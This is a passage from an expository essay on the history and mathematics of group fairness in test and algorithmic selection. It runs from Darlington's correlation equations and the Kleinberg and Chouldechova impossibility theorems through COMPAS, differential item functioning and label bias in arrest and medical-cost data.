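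**Cleary:** corr(A,R) = corr(A,Y) ÷ corr(R,Y)

Thorndike's definition becomes simpler still:

**Thorndike:** corr(A,R) = corr(A,Y)

The gap between the groups is then the same size on the exam as in grades. If scores and grades also have distributions of the same shape, and there are as many places as people who would succeed, a single cutoff admits a share of each group equal to the share who would succeed. With fewer places, the shares admitted are only approximately proportional to the shares who would succeed.

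Darlington's third equation comes from the reversed regression line, which estimates scores from grades. Its errors are R − corr(R,Y) × Y, and the same step as before gives

**Reversed line:** corr(A,R) = corr(A,Y) × corr(R,Y)

Students who earned the same grades then had, on average, the same exam scores whatever their group. Cole noted in a footnote that her equal opportunity rule satisfies this equation, but an exam can satisfy the equation and still break her rule. The rule treats all students above the pass mark alike, and those from a stronger group tend to be further above it, so they can have higher exam scores and a better chance of admission.

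The fourth equation, which Darlington called "starkly simple" and did not dwell on, rules out any gap on the exam:

**No gap:** corr(A,R) = 0

Setting Cleary's equation equal to Thorndike's gives corr(A,Y) = corr(A,Y) × corr(R,Y). This is true only if corr(A,Y) = 0, meaning the groups have the same average grades, or corr(R,Y) = 1, meaning the exam predicts perfectly. Setting either equation equal to the one for the reversed line has the same result. Thorndike had written that his definition and Cleary's "will always be in conflict", but Darlington's algebra shows these two exceptions.

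According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Darlington graphed the equations with corr(A,Y) fixed at 0.2. The table gives the value of corr(A,R) that each equation requires.

| corr(R,Y) | Cleary | Thorndike | Reversed line | No gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

Cole's case B, where one regression line fits everyone, is close to the row for 0.5. From its figures, corr(A,Y) works out to about 0.20 and corr(R,Y) to about 0.53. Its corr(A,R) is 0.37, as Cleary's equation requires. The exam would have to separate the groups about half as much to satisfy Thorndike's equation.

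As the exam gets worse, Cleary's equation allows a larger gap between groups, and the reversed line allows a smaller one. If corr(R,Y) falls below 0.2, Cleary's equation requires a correlation above 1, so no exam can satisfy it. Thorndike's value is always the geometric mean of the other two. Darlington considered it as a compromise but remarked that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". Even a perfect exam violates the no-gap equation, because it reproduces any gap in grades.

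Hutchinson and Mitchell say that the reversed line makes the errors in predicting grades uncorrelated with group, but the derivation above shows that Cleary's equation does this, not the reversed line.

### What the correlations leave out

Darlington's equations are about averages and straight lines, while sufficiency and separation are about whole distributions. Hutchinson and Mitchell say that Cleary's equation is equivalent to sufficiency, and the reversed line to separation, when A, R and Y follow a multivariate bell curve. Taken literally, this condition can't be met with two groups, because A has only two values. The equivalences do hold if scores and grades follow a two-variable bell curve within each group, with the same spreads and the same correlation in both, so that the groups differ only in their averages. Under that condition, the no-gap equation is also equivalent to independence.

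Without that condition, the selection rules can conflict even when equal outcomes make Darlington's equations agree. In Cole's case C, the two groups have the same average scores and the same average grades, so both correlations with A are zero and all four equations hold. Yet Cleary's rule admits one minority applicant and Cole's admits 27. The groups differ in how well the exam predicts their grades, which a correlation with A does not measure.

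The opposite mismatch can also occur. Suppose grades level off among the highest scorers. A straight line will then predict grades that are too high for them. If one group has more high scorers, the line's errors will correlate with group membership, even if every score means the same thing for both groups.

### Petersen and Novick's pairs

In 1976, Petersen and Novick added a converse to Cole's rule and to Linn's, extending Cole's to separation and Linn's to sufficiency. If capable applicants from both groups should have the same chance of admission, as Cole's rule requires, it seems just as reasonable that applicants who would fail should have the same chance of rejection.

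According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Petersen and Novick recommended neither pair because they believed each could hold only in unusual circumstances. In particular, they claimed that equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates together require equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell call this a flaw in Petersen and Novick's reasoning.

The charge is correct, and the example that opened the previous section proves it. There the base rates were 50% and 80%, yet the college admitted 80% of the applicants who would succeed and 40% of those who would fail in both groups. Linn's pair doesn't need equal base rates either:

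| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted, would succeed | 18 | 72 |
| Admitted, would fail | 2 | 8 |
| Rejected, would succeed | 32 | 8 |
| Rejected, would fail | 48 | 12 |

The base rates are again 50% and 80%. In both groups, 90% of the admitted students and 40% of the rejected students would succeed.

Equal base rates are not enough for Cole's pair, either. In case C, half of each group would succeed, and Cole's rule gives both groups the same true positive rate. But the college admits about 22% of the minority applicants who would fail, compared with about 4% of the majority applicants who would fail.

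Still, Petersen and Novick had a point about unusual circumstances. A college with one exam can choose only two cutoffs, one for each group, but it has to fill its places, equalize the true positive rates and equalize the true negative rates. That gives three equations in two unknowns, which usually have no solution, whatever the base rates.

Hardt, Price and Srebro found a way around this in 2016 by letting the cutoff in each group vary at random, which in effect adds a partial lottery. The lottery applies to the group whose outcomes are easier to predict, because its decisions must become as inaccurate as the other group's. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) applied such rules to scores from models they trained on the COMPAS defendants' data and two income datasets, using ten random splits of each. In every split, exact separation left the harder-to-predict group no worse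 off.

Base rates do matter for Thorndike's pair. Suppose the number admitted is k times the number who would succeed in each group, and the number rejected is m times the number who would fail. With 100 applicants per group and base rates of 50% and 80%, everyone is either admitted or rejected, so

50k + 50m = 100

80k + 20m = 100

The only solution is k = m = 1. Petersen and Novick proved more generally that both definitions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the college admits exactly as many people from each group as would succeed.

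By the end of the decade, specialists widely knew that the definitions conflicted. In a January 1979 report, Lewis cited several authors who had found that the major definitions led to contradictory conclusions. He also noted that Hunter and Schmidt, who wrote together on the subject, admitted they could not agree on a definition.

### The theorems of 2016 and 2017

The COMPAS dispute turned on whether a calibrated score could also have equal error rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, answered the question for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions:

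- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who would succeed have the same average score in both groups.
- People who would fail have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

The proof needs little more than the pair of equations for Thorndike's rule. Take 100 people from each group, with base rates of 50% and 80% again. If the scores are calibrated, the 100 scores in Group 1 must add up to 50, because people with a score of 0.7 succeed 70% of the time, and so on for every score. In Group 2 they must add up to 80. Let x be the average score of people who would fail and y the average score of people who would succeed. The other two conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so

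50x + 50y = 50

20x + 80y = 80

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means that everyone who would fail has a score of 0 and everyone who would succeed has a score of 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and many values of x and y would work. For example, giving everyone the base rate as their score would be fair in all three senses, but the scores would not help anyone choose between people.

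The theorem holds whether the scores come from a computer or a committee, whether or not they take group into account, and even if they include an element of chance. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score nearly meets the three conditions, either the groups have nearly equal base rates or prediction is nearly perfect.

Soon afterwards, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity for yes-or-no decisions. Write p for the base rate, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. As a share of the whole group, the true positives are p × TPR. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false positives, by the definition of predictive value. Dividing the false positives by the share who would fail, 1 − p, gives

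FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Let the first two both be 80% in the familiar groups:

Group 1: FPR = 1 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 20%

Group 2: FPR = 4 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 80%

In Group 2 the college now admits 80% of those who would succeed and 80% of those who would fail. In this example, making two measures match has left the exam no better than a lottery for choosing among that group's applicants.

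Chouldechova then worked out how unequal error rates affect sentences. Suppose a court gives low-risk defendants one year and high-risk defendants three, and that the false positive rates are the 20% and 80% just calculated. Defendants who would not have reoffended then serve an average of 1.4 years in one group and 2.6 in the other. The difference is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the two extra years given to high-risk defendants.

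### How much was new

Combining Darlington's equations two at a time gives the same exceptions as the modern theorems, in the form in which Smola and Smola prove them:

| Conditions | Darlington's equations agree only if | Modern theorem: possible only with |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency and separation | corr(A,Y) = 0 or corr(R,Y) = 1 | Equal base rates or a perfect score |
| Sufficiency and independence | corr(A,Y) = 0 | Equal base rates |
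| Separation and independence | corr(A,Y) = 0 or corr(R,Y) = 0 | Equal base rates or a score that predicts nothing |

In the first row, the parallel is close enough that Darlington's algebra can prove the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. If the score is a calibrated probability, the average outcome at each score lies exactly on a straight line, so Cleary's equation holds without any assumption about bell curves. If the outcome is yes or no, there are only two average scores, one for each outcome, and a straight line always passes through two points. The other two conditions set by Kleinberg and colleagues therefore give the equation for the reversed line exactly. Their theorem follows from combining the two equations, so someone who applied Darlington's algebra to parole prediction in 1971 could have proved it in a few lines.

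The later work added things that the old algebra lacks. Separation and sufficiency in their full form cover every score or decision, without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions, whereas Darlington compared only averages along a straight line. Chouldechova's identity expresses the conflict in rates that an auditor can calculate. Darlington's exceptions are exact, so they don't show what happens when a score is slightly unfair.

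Smola and Smola have a neat answer for that last case. For yes-or-no decisions, it says that in each group

TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in admission rates + larger gap in error rates) ÷ gap in base rates

The left side measures how well the decisions separate successes from failures. In the example that opened the previous section, it is 80% − 40%, or 40 points. The admission rates were 60% and 72%, the error rates matched, and the base rates differed by 30 points, so the limit is 12 ÷ 30, or 40 points, and the college is already at it. To halve the gap in admission rates while keeping the error rates equal, the college would have to give up half of the exam's power to distinguish applicants. It could do this by ignoring the exam for a random half of the applicants and treating everyone in that half the same way.

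Their paper takes its title from a broader theorem, that no finite checklist of fairness measures can certify a model as fair. For any such list, two groups can pass every check and still differ in a way that another check would detect. The theorem is true, but it counts every difference between the groups' data as a potential unfairness, and many people would not object to a lending model merely because one group is older on average.

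The older work was also broader in that Darlington's equations and Cleary's regression lines apply to grades on a continuous scale, while Kleinberg et al. and Chouldechova deal with yes-or-no outcomes.

### Does the conflict matter in practice?

Few employers would require two error rates to match exactly. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined how many more outcomes become possible when small differences are allowed. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and used a computer to count the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value that were arithmetically possible for two groups. Across all pairs of base rates, they found 3,640 combinations when the measures had to match exactly, all of them with equal base rates, and 199,314 when the measures could differ by up to ten points. With a tolerance of five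 points, many combinations were still possible for base rates up to 20 points apart, and Bell and colleagues say that gaps of 10 to 15 points are common. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) likewise argues that the impossibility results often overstate practical trade-offs.

Five points can still be a lot when the rates are low. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, with base rates of 50% and 80%.

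| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 50% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 91% | 95% |

Every gap is within five points, so this passes all three tests despite a 30-point difference in base rates. But people who would fail are twice as likely to be false positives if they are in Group 2. ProPublica's main complaint about COMPAS concerned a ratio of about this size. An auditor who measured ratios instead of differences would still find most of the conflict.

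Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in five real datasets. They fixed the number of people to select, capped the predictive value at 70%, and searched for a group that satisfied all the tolerances without lowering the predictive value. In New York census data on employment, where the base rates for the two sexes were 44% and 49%, they found such a group however many people they selected. In data on diabetes among patients in Bangladesh, where 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the condition, they found one only when selecting 5 to 10% of the patients. In data on a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% in rural areas and 9% in cities, they found none.

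These results can overstate how achievable fair selection is in practice, because the search used everyone's actual outcomes. It showed that a fair selection existed among the people in the data, but a model that has to select people before their outcomes are known might never produce it.

Other researchers have changed the problem instead of loosening the tolerances. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a result by Reich and Vijaykumar, who require the scores to be calibrated but require equal error rates only for the decisions made with them. Both requirements can be met at once under conditions they specify. This does not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, because they required equal average scores. It does not contradict Chouldechova either, because the predictive values of the decisions can still differ.

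The same paper discusses work by Jung and colleagues on people who respond to the rule itself, for instance by committing fewer crimes if punishment is more likely. When the evidence about guilt is equally good in both groups, the rule that minimizes crime has equal error rates. This is because a person's incentive to obey the law depends on how much more likely punishment is for the guilty than for the innocent, not on base rates. Equal error rates are then a by-product of a sensible policy, but they remain incompatible with equal predictive values.

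In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Green argues that the dilemma arises because researchers frame the question too narrowly, judging a single decision in isolation from the conditions around it. A college that treats applicants with similar grades and scores alike may satisfy a formal standard of equality and still pass on the effects of unequal schools. He proposes reducing both the social disparities that feed into a decision and the harm to people who receive an unfavorable one.

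Both proposals correspond to terms in Chouldechova's equations. Better schooling for the disadvantaged group would bring the base rates closer together, which would shrink the difference in false positive rates that comes from p/(1 − p). Lighter penalties would reduce the consequences of whatever difference remains. If false positive rates were 20% and 80% and high-risk defendants served two extra months, innocent people in the worse-off group would serve about five weeks longer on average than those in the other group. If high-risk defendants served two extra years, the gap would be more than a year.

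The theorems therefore still hold under Green's proposal, which changes the conditions that make their consequences harmful. I think he is right that this is often the better use of reformers' effort, but schools and penalties change slowly, and a judge deciding today whether to release someone still needs a rule for groups with different base rates.

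## When the yardstick is itself biased

Every modern definition of fairness discussed so far, except independence, depends on the criterion to show whom the college should have admitted. If professors mark one group's essays too harshly, some students counted as failures did good work, and every error rate calculated from those grades is wrong.

In 1971 Thorndike assumed, for the sake of argument, that the criterion was a sound and unbiased measure of success, but he warned that this was an oversimplification. Psychologists who worked on personnel selection had worried about the problem for longer. In *The theory and classification of criterion bias* (1950), Brogden and Taylor wrote that wartime testing programs had recognized the importance of the criterion, but that few people had thought systematically about how to construct one. Constructing one raises the problem of bias. A criterion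 can be deficient, meaning that it leaves out part of what success is, or contaminated, meaning that it includes something irrelevant. First-year grades are both deficient and contaminated, because they leave out whether the student ever graduates and depend on how strictly the student's professors mark.

The worst case is a criterion that shares the test's bias. Suppose a company tests applicants for sales jobs in formal English, and managers later rate the new employees partly on their accents. Immigrants who sell as much as their colleagues get lower test scores and lower ratings. The test may then predict the ratings equally well for immigrants and their colleagues, so Cleary's method would not detect the bias.

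### Why predictions of Black students' grades run too high

Most studies found that Black students earned lower college grades than their test scores predicted, though many people in the late 1960s had expected the opposite. In one of the largest studies, published in 1994, Ramist, Lewis and McCamley-Jenkins examined about 46,000 students at 45 colleges. When they used one equation for all students to predict first-year grades from SAT scores and high school grades, Black students earned on average 0.16 of a grade point less than predicted, about half the step from a B to a B-plus. When they used high school grades alone, the shortfall was 0.35. The overprediction was larger without the SAT, so the SAT can't be its only source.

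Under Cleary's definition, a test that overpredicts Black students' grades is biased in their favor, but biased grades would produce the same result. If professors gave Black students 0.16 of a point less than their work deserved, the test correctly predicted the grades they should have received. A regression cannot distinguish this from a biased test, because its only measure of students' work is the grades that professors recorded. Black students may also have done worse work for reasons that arose at college, such as money troubles or the fear of confirming a stereotype. Their grades would then be accurate, but they would be poor evidence that the students' test scores had been too high.

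Linn and Werts showed in 1971 that the gap can also appear when neither the exam nor the grades are biased. Suppose each applicant has a true ability θ, measured in exam points, and scores θ plus or minus some luck on the day. The exam's *reliability*, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from ability. In a group with average μ, the best estimate of the ability of someone who scored R is

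estimated θ = ρR + (1 − ρ)μ

Let the reliability be 0.8. An applicant who scores 80 has an estimated ability of 78 if the group's average is 70, but only 76 if the average is 60. High scorers in the second group have, on average, had more luck. If each point of ability is worth b grade points in both groups, there are now two parallel regression lines, and the vertical distance between them is

gap = b × (1 − ρ) × (μ₁ − μ₂)

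A common line falls between the two, so it overpredicts the grades of the lower-scoring group.

This effect is probably too small to explain everything. Suppose the groups are one standard deviation apart in ability, and a standard deviation of ability is worth 0.4 of a grade point. With a reliability of 0.9, the gap is only 0.04 of a grade point. A gap of 0.16 would require a reliability of 0.6. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, report that the reliability of tests like the SAT is typically over 0.80 and often over 0.90, but they point out that these figures describe the general population. Students tend to apply to colleges that suit their scores, so the applicants to any one college are more alike, and the same exam is less reliable among them.

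Linn and Werts also pointed to missing predictors. Suppose a calculus course at school adds 0.2 to a student's college grades, and among applicants with the same exam score, 70% of one group and 30% of the other have taken it. If the equation ignores calculus, the two groups' regression lines will be 0.08 apart. The figures from the 45 colleges fit this explanation, since adding a second predictor cut the error by more than half. Women's grades show a similar problem in the other direction. Test scores underpredict them, partly because women and men take different courses.

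Darlington's reversed regression line can lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose Black students average one standard deviation lower on the exam and half a standard deviation lower in grades, and the correlation between the two is 0.4 within each race. Among students with the same score, Black students' grades are then 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.1 standard deviations lower, so the exam looks biased in their favor. Among students with the same grades, Black students' scores are 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 standard deviations lower, so the exam looks strongly biased against them. Birnbaum described this kind of contradiction in 1979, and Borsboom and his co-authors take it as a reason to stop defining bias through prediction at all.

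### Testing the questions

*Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model*, a paper from 1976, divides research on bias by whether the standard of comparison is outside the test, like college grades, or inside it. From the late 1970s testing researchers turned increasingly to the inside. They treated ability as a latent variable and required that people with the same ability have the same distribution of scores whatever their group:

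P₁(R given θ) = P₂(R given θ)

This is *measurement invariance*. It has the same form as separation of the score, but with ability θ in place of the outcome, so biased grades cannot distort it. The drawback is that nobody can observe θ.

A question shows *differential item functioning*, or DIF, if it is harder for one group than for another among people of equal ability. In practice, testing researchers estimate ability from the rest of the test. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, adapted a method from medical statistics to look for DIF. ETS had just agreed to a legal settlement over biased test questions and needed a practical method.

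Suppose 600 people from each of two groups answer a reading question that depends on knowing that a regatta is a boat race. An analyst sorts them into three bands by total test score. Real analyses use many narrow bands, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Total score | Group 1: right, wrong | Group 2: right, wrong | Share right: Group 1, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40, 60 | 75, 225 | 40%, 25% |
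| Middle | 120, 80 | 90, 120 | 60%, 43% |
| High | 240, 60 | 60, 30 | 80%, 67% |
| Everyone | 400, 200 | 225, 375 | 67%, 38% |

The bottom row shows a gap of 29 percentage points, partly because Group 2 has more low scorers. Even if its members had done as well as Group 1 in every band, only 53% of them would have answered correctly, compared with 67% of Group 1. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call the overall difference *impact* to distinguish it from DIF. DIF concerns only differences within a band, and here Group 1 does better in all three.

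The Mantel-Haenszel procedure combines the bands into one number. In each band, let a and b be the numbers of right and wrong answers in Group 1, c and d the same for Group 2, and T the total number of people. Then

α = sum of (a × d ÷ T) ÷ sum of (b × c ÷ T)

For the regatta question, α is 76.1 ÷ 38.0, or 2. At the same total score, the odds of a right answer are twice as high in Group 1. A fair question should have an α near 1. ETS converts α to its own scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives −1.6 here. ETS puts values beyond 1.5 in either direction in its most serious category if chance is an unlikely explanation.

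Someone then has to read the question. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, describes DIF as necessary but not sufficient for bias. Knowledge of regattas is probably irrelevant to a reading test, so the test maker should drop the question, but it may be exactly what an exam for sailing instructors is meant to test. A reader can also notice questions that offend some test takers, which statistics seldom detect, as Camilli (2006) observes in *Test fairness*.

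The main weakness is that test-takers are matched on total score. *An Analytical Evaluation of Two Common-Odds Ratios as Population Indicators of DIF* (Pommerich, Spray and Parshall, 1995) calls this score a surrogate for ability, but it is a good one only if most of the test is fair. Suppose the instructions on a 50-question mathematics test are in difficult English, and everyone in Group 2 gets five fewer questions right as a result, with the effect spread evenly over the test. Someone who should have scored 35 scores 30, and the analyst compares that person with members of Group 1 who really are at the level of 30. They do about equally well on each question, so no question shows DIF, although the whole test is biased. If only half the questions have the problem, the other half will seem to favor Group 2.

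A subtler fault is that a question that works identically in both groups may still fail the Mantel-Haenszel test. Zwick (1989) found in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* that such a question will always pass under the Rasch model, in which questions differ only in difficulty, but may fail if some questions distinguish strong from weak students more sharply than others.

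Burton and Burton found in 1993 that differences in average scores between groups had not narrowed substantially after testing organizations adopted DIF screening. One would expect this result if few questions had been biased to begin with, but also if the bias ran through whole tests, and DIF screening cannot distinguish between the two.

### Fair measurement conflicts with equal prediction

It would be convenient if a test that measured ability equally well in both groups also passed Cleary's test. In 1997 Millsap proved that it generally does not. He assumed that one ability lies behind both the exam and the grades, and that both measure it in the same way in each group. These are the conditions under which Linn and Werts's gap appears. The formula

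gap = b × (1 − ρ) × (μ₁ − μ₂)

is zero only if the groups have the same average ability, the exam contains no luck, or ability has no effect on grades. If one group's abilities are also more spread out, the exam is more reliable in that group, and the lines differ in slope as well as height. A year later, in *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998), he gave two theorems on when lines of equal slope can differ in height although measurement is invariant.

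The result also works in reverse. If two groups differ in ability and an imperfect exam still has one regression line for both, then the exam must be measuring the groups differently. Return to the exam with a reliability of 0.8 and group averages of 70 and 60. A test maker who wanted the lines to coincide could add questions that cost everyone in Group 2 an extra 2.5 points regardless of ability. A score of 80 in Group 2 would then be worth 82.5 on the original exam, and the best estimate of ability would be

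0.8 × 82.5 + 0.2 × 60 = 78

which matches Group 1. The exam would now pass Cleary's test because it was biased against Group 2.

This makes Cleary's results harder to interpret. She found no significant difference between the lines at two colleges. But if the students there differed in the ability that the SAT measures, perhaps because of unequal schooling, a fair exam would have produced a modest gap between the lines, and exactly equal lines would have been evidence of bias against the lower-scoring group. Her study included few Black students at each college, so it could easily have missed such a gap.

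Borsboom and colleagues think psychologists should choose measurement invariance. Besides the problem of the added questions, they object that a test's bias would otherwise depend on which outcome a researcher chose and when. The same exam might be unbiased for first-year grades and biased for graduation. A college could reply that it admits students because of what they will do later, and that its predictions for some of them will be wrong if it uses an invariant exam with one regression line. It could avoid the error by using a separate line for each group, but then it would treat applicants with the same score differently.

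### An invariant test still makes unequal errors

Borsboom and his colleagues then asked whether an invariant test would at least make mistakes at the same rate in each group. Several colleagues whom they consulted thought that it would. In their model, the score depends on ability in a straight line, plus some luck:

R = τ + λθ + error

Measurement invariance means that τ, λ and the spread of the errors are the same in both groups. Applicants are suitable if their ability is above some level, and the college accepts applicants whose scores are above a cutoff. Under invariance, applicants with the same ability have the same chance of acceptance in either group. Suitable applicants as a whole can still have a better chance in one group than in the other, because their abilities may be distributed differently above the required level.

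A test can reject suitable applicants from two groups at different rates because one group may have more people near the borderline. In the paper's example, everyone is suitable, but some people are one unit above the minimum ability and others are two units above it. By chance, the test rejects 16% of those one unit above and 2% of those two units above, whatever their group. In Group L, 80% of people are one unit above the minimum, compared with 20% in Group H.

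Group L: 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 2% = 13% wrongly rejected

Group H: 0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 2% = 5% wrongly rejected

Borsboom and colleagues identify this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup changes when the subgroups are combined. Infra-marginality in lending has the same cause.

They proved that if abilities follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the group with the higher average always has a higher true positive rate and a higher positive predictive value, so the test is better at accepting its members. The group with the lower average has a lower false positive rate, and a larger share of its rejected applicants are truly unsuitable, so the test is better at rejecting its members.

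To see how large the differences might be, they simulated two groups of equal size with averages one standard deviation apart. They selected either the top 5% or the top 25% of everyone, and varied the test's reliability from 1.00 (perfect) to 0.70. With an imperfect test, the true positive rates of the two groups differed by 5 to 10 percentage points. The positive predictive values differed by as much as 20 points when the test was unreliable. The gaps among rejected and unsuitable people were smaller, and were serious only when the college selected 25%.

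COMPAS fits all four parts of the pattern if we treat Black defendants as the group with the higher average, since a larger share of them were rearrested. Their false positive rate and positive predictive value were both higher, as they would be with an invariant test. In ProPublica's counts, they also had a higher true positive rate, 72% compared with 52%, and a smaller share of those rated low-risk avoided rearrest, 65% compared with 71%. The gap in error rates that ProPublica found is therefore not, by itself, evidence of biased measurement. But the pattern doesn't prove that COMPAS measured risk in the same way for both races, since a biased score could produce the same four differences.

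One response, based on the formula for estimating ability, is to adjust each score toward the average of the person's group. This would make the estimates more accurate, but it would also mark people down for belonging to the lower-scoring group. The statistician Howard Wainer told Borsboom and his colleagues that such adjustments are fine when a test is a measurement, as in diagnosing a disease, but not when it is a contest for a place. They tended to agree, but added that refusing to adjust has its own drawbacks. If more of the minority students a college admits then drop out, people may think this confirms their prejudices.

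Their preferred remedy was to make the test more precise near the cutoff, where the errors occur. The college could give anyone who scores near the cutoff extra questions whose difficulty is close to the ability required. Lengthening the whole test would be expensive and would waste effort on people far from the cutoff. Lengthening it only for the weaker group would treat the groups differently and widen the gap in false positive rates. They called their method the "dog bone" because a plot of scores against abilities would be narrow in the middle and wide at both ends. It would reduce the differences in error rates without eliminating them, and each college would need its own extra questions because each has its own cutoff.

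The original paper also covered groups with different spreads, and there it contained mistakes. Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, corrected them; Romeijn had been one of the original authors. Two inequalities, about unsuitable and rejected people, pointed the wrong way. The conditions also compared the ratio of average to spread in each group, a comparison that makes sense only if the minimum ability is set at zero. The correct quantity is

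(μ − θ_c) ÷ σ

where θ_c is the minimum ability and σ is the group's spread. In a bell curve, this quantity determines the share of the group that is suitable, so it is the base rate in another form. If the group with the higher base rate is also more spread out, it has the higher true positive rate and positive predictive value. If the group with the lower base rate is more spread out, it has the lower false positive rate, and a larger share of the people rejected from it are unsuitable.

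The main conclusion still held. Heesen and Romeijn showed that it holds as long as the chance of acceptance rises with ability and the groups' abilities follow the same general shape, from a broad family that includes the bell curve. It therefore doesn't depend on bell curves or a straight line. They see the theorems of Kleinberg and Chouldechova as a related discovery, presumably made independently. Measurement invariance is a stronger assumption than those theorems require, but it makes it possible to predict which group will suffer which error.

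### Arrests, medical bills and other labels

Machine-learning researchers call bias in the criterion *label bias*. It does harm twice because developers use the labels both to train a model and to check it. For instance, COMPAS is supposed to predict crime, but ProPublica and its critics had only arrest records, and an arrest requires police action as well as an offense.

Suppose 1,000 defendants from each of two groups are released, and half of each group reoffend. In both groups, a risk score labels 60% of the reoffenders and 20% of the others high risk, so it is fair by every standard in the COMPAS dispute. Police catch 80% of the reoffenders in Group 1 but only 50% in Group 2.

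| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, rearrested | 240 | 150 |
| High risk, not rearrested | 160 | 250 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 160 | 100 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 440 | 500 |
| False positive rate, from arrests | 27% | 33% |
| False positive rate, from actual crimes | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value, from arrests | 60% | 38% |
| Positive predictive value, from actual crimes | 75% | 75% |

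An auditor with only arrest records would conclude that the score is biased against Group 2, the group that police watch less. A developer who tried to correct this apparent bias would raise Group 1's scores relative to Group 2's, which would make a fair score unfair.

The gap between arrests and actual crime varies by offense. Black and white Americans report using marijuana at similar rates, but the American Civil Liberties Union calculated in 2020 that Black people were 3.6 times as likely as white people to be arrested for possessing it. The gap is probably smaller for serious violence, which police investigate more consistently. Researchers cannot calculate its size in Broward County from the COMPAS data, because the data do not include undetected crimes.

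Sometimes a better label exists. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial model that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The model predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so even though the model predicted costs accurately, Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the model would select automatically. The researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5% if patients had been selected by actual illness. They could find this out only because they had medical records as well as bills.

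Jacobs and Wallach argued more generally in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) that many harms come from a mismatch between a *construct*, meaning the unobservable thing someone wants to know, and the data that stand in for it. Need is a construct, and cost is one way to measure it. The risk of committing a crime is also a construct, and arrest is a poor measure of it. They borrowed checks from testing and the social sciences, such as whether a measure covers everything the construct includes and whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing. These checks can expose a bad label, as a comparison of bills with illness did, but they can't supply a good one. They also require someone to say what the construct is, and a developer of a model that predicts clicks on advertisements may never have had one in mind.

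Suk and Han borrowed the statistics of DIF more directly in 2024. Their *differential algorithmic functioning* compares an algorithm's decisions about people from different groups who are equal on what they call a fair variable. They adapted the Mantel-Haenszel procedure and two other DIF methods, and applied them to algorithms that decide which American schoolchildren should repeat a grade. The table for the regatta question would work here with "held back a year" in place of "right" and bands of school achievement in place of bands of total score. The approach can also distinguish an algorithm that disadvantages a group at every level of achievement from one that does so only at some levels.

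In DIF, though, the matching variable comes from dozens of other questions that test makers wrote to measure the same ability. An algorithm usually produces one decision per person, so the analyst has to bring in the fair variable from outside. If that variable is the recorded outcome, the condition is separation, which depends on the label. If it is something else, such as achievement on an earlier test, it may also be biased, and people may disagree about whether it is the right basis for comparison. Causal versions of DIF try to justify this choice better.

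*FairTree* borrows another technique from testing, one that finds groups for whom a question's difficulty differs, without anyone naming the groups beforehand. It applies the technique to a model's errors instead of answers to questions. To check for bias by age, for example, it orders people from youngest to oldest and keeps a running total of the differences between each person's error and the average error. If the errors are unrelated to age, the total stays near zero. If the total moves further from zero than chance would explain, the program splits the sample at the age where it is furthest from zero and repeats the search within each part. Unlike some earlier tools, it does not require age to be divided into brackets first.

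The program also separates two kinds of unfairness. A model that marks essays might consistently give non-native speakers half a point too little, which is bias. Or it might mark some of their essays correctly and others almost at random, which is variance. Although the technique came from research on DIF, both kinds are familiar from the 1960s and 1970s, when Cleary looked for the first and Einhorn and Bass allowed for the second. Like them, *FairTree* measures errors against the recorded outcome. If human markers gave the non-native speakers' essays marks that were too low, it would find no errors in a model that reproduced those marks perfectly.

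## Explaining a disparity: causal reasoning in both fields

A program that finds larger errors for one group does not show what causes them. The psychologist Anne Anastasi made this point about tests in 1961, before the formal definitions of fairness existed. "No test can eliminate causality," she wrote, and no score can reveal the origin of the behavior it reflects. A good reading test will show that some children read poorly whether the cause is bad schools or bad eyesight. She thought psychologists who compare groups with a test can directly answer only one question: "How do these groups differ under existing cultural conditions?"

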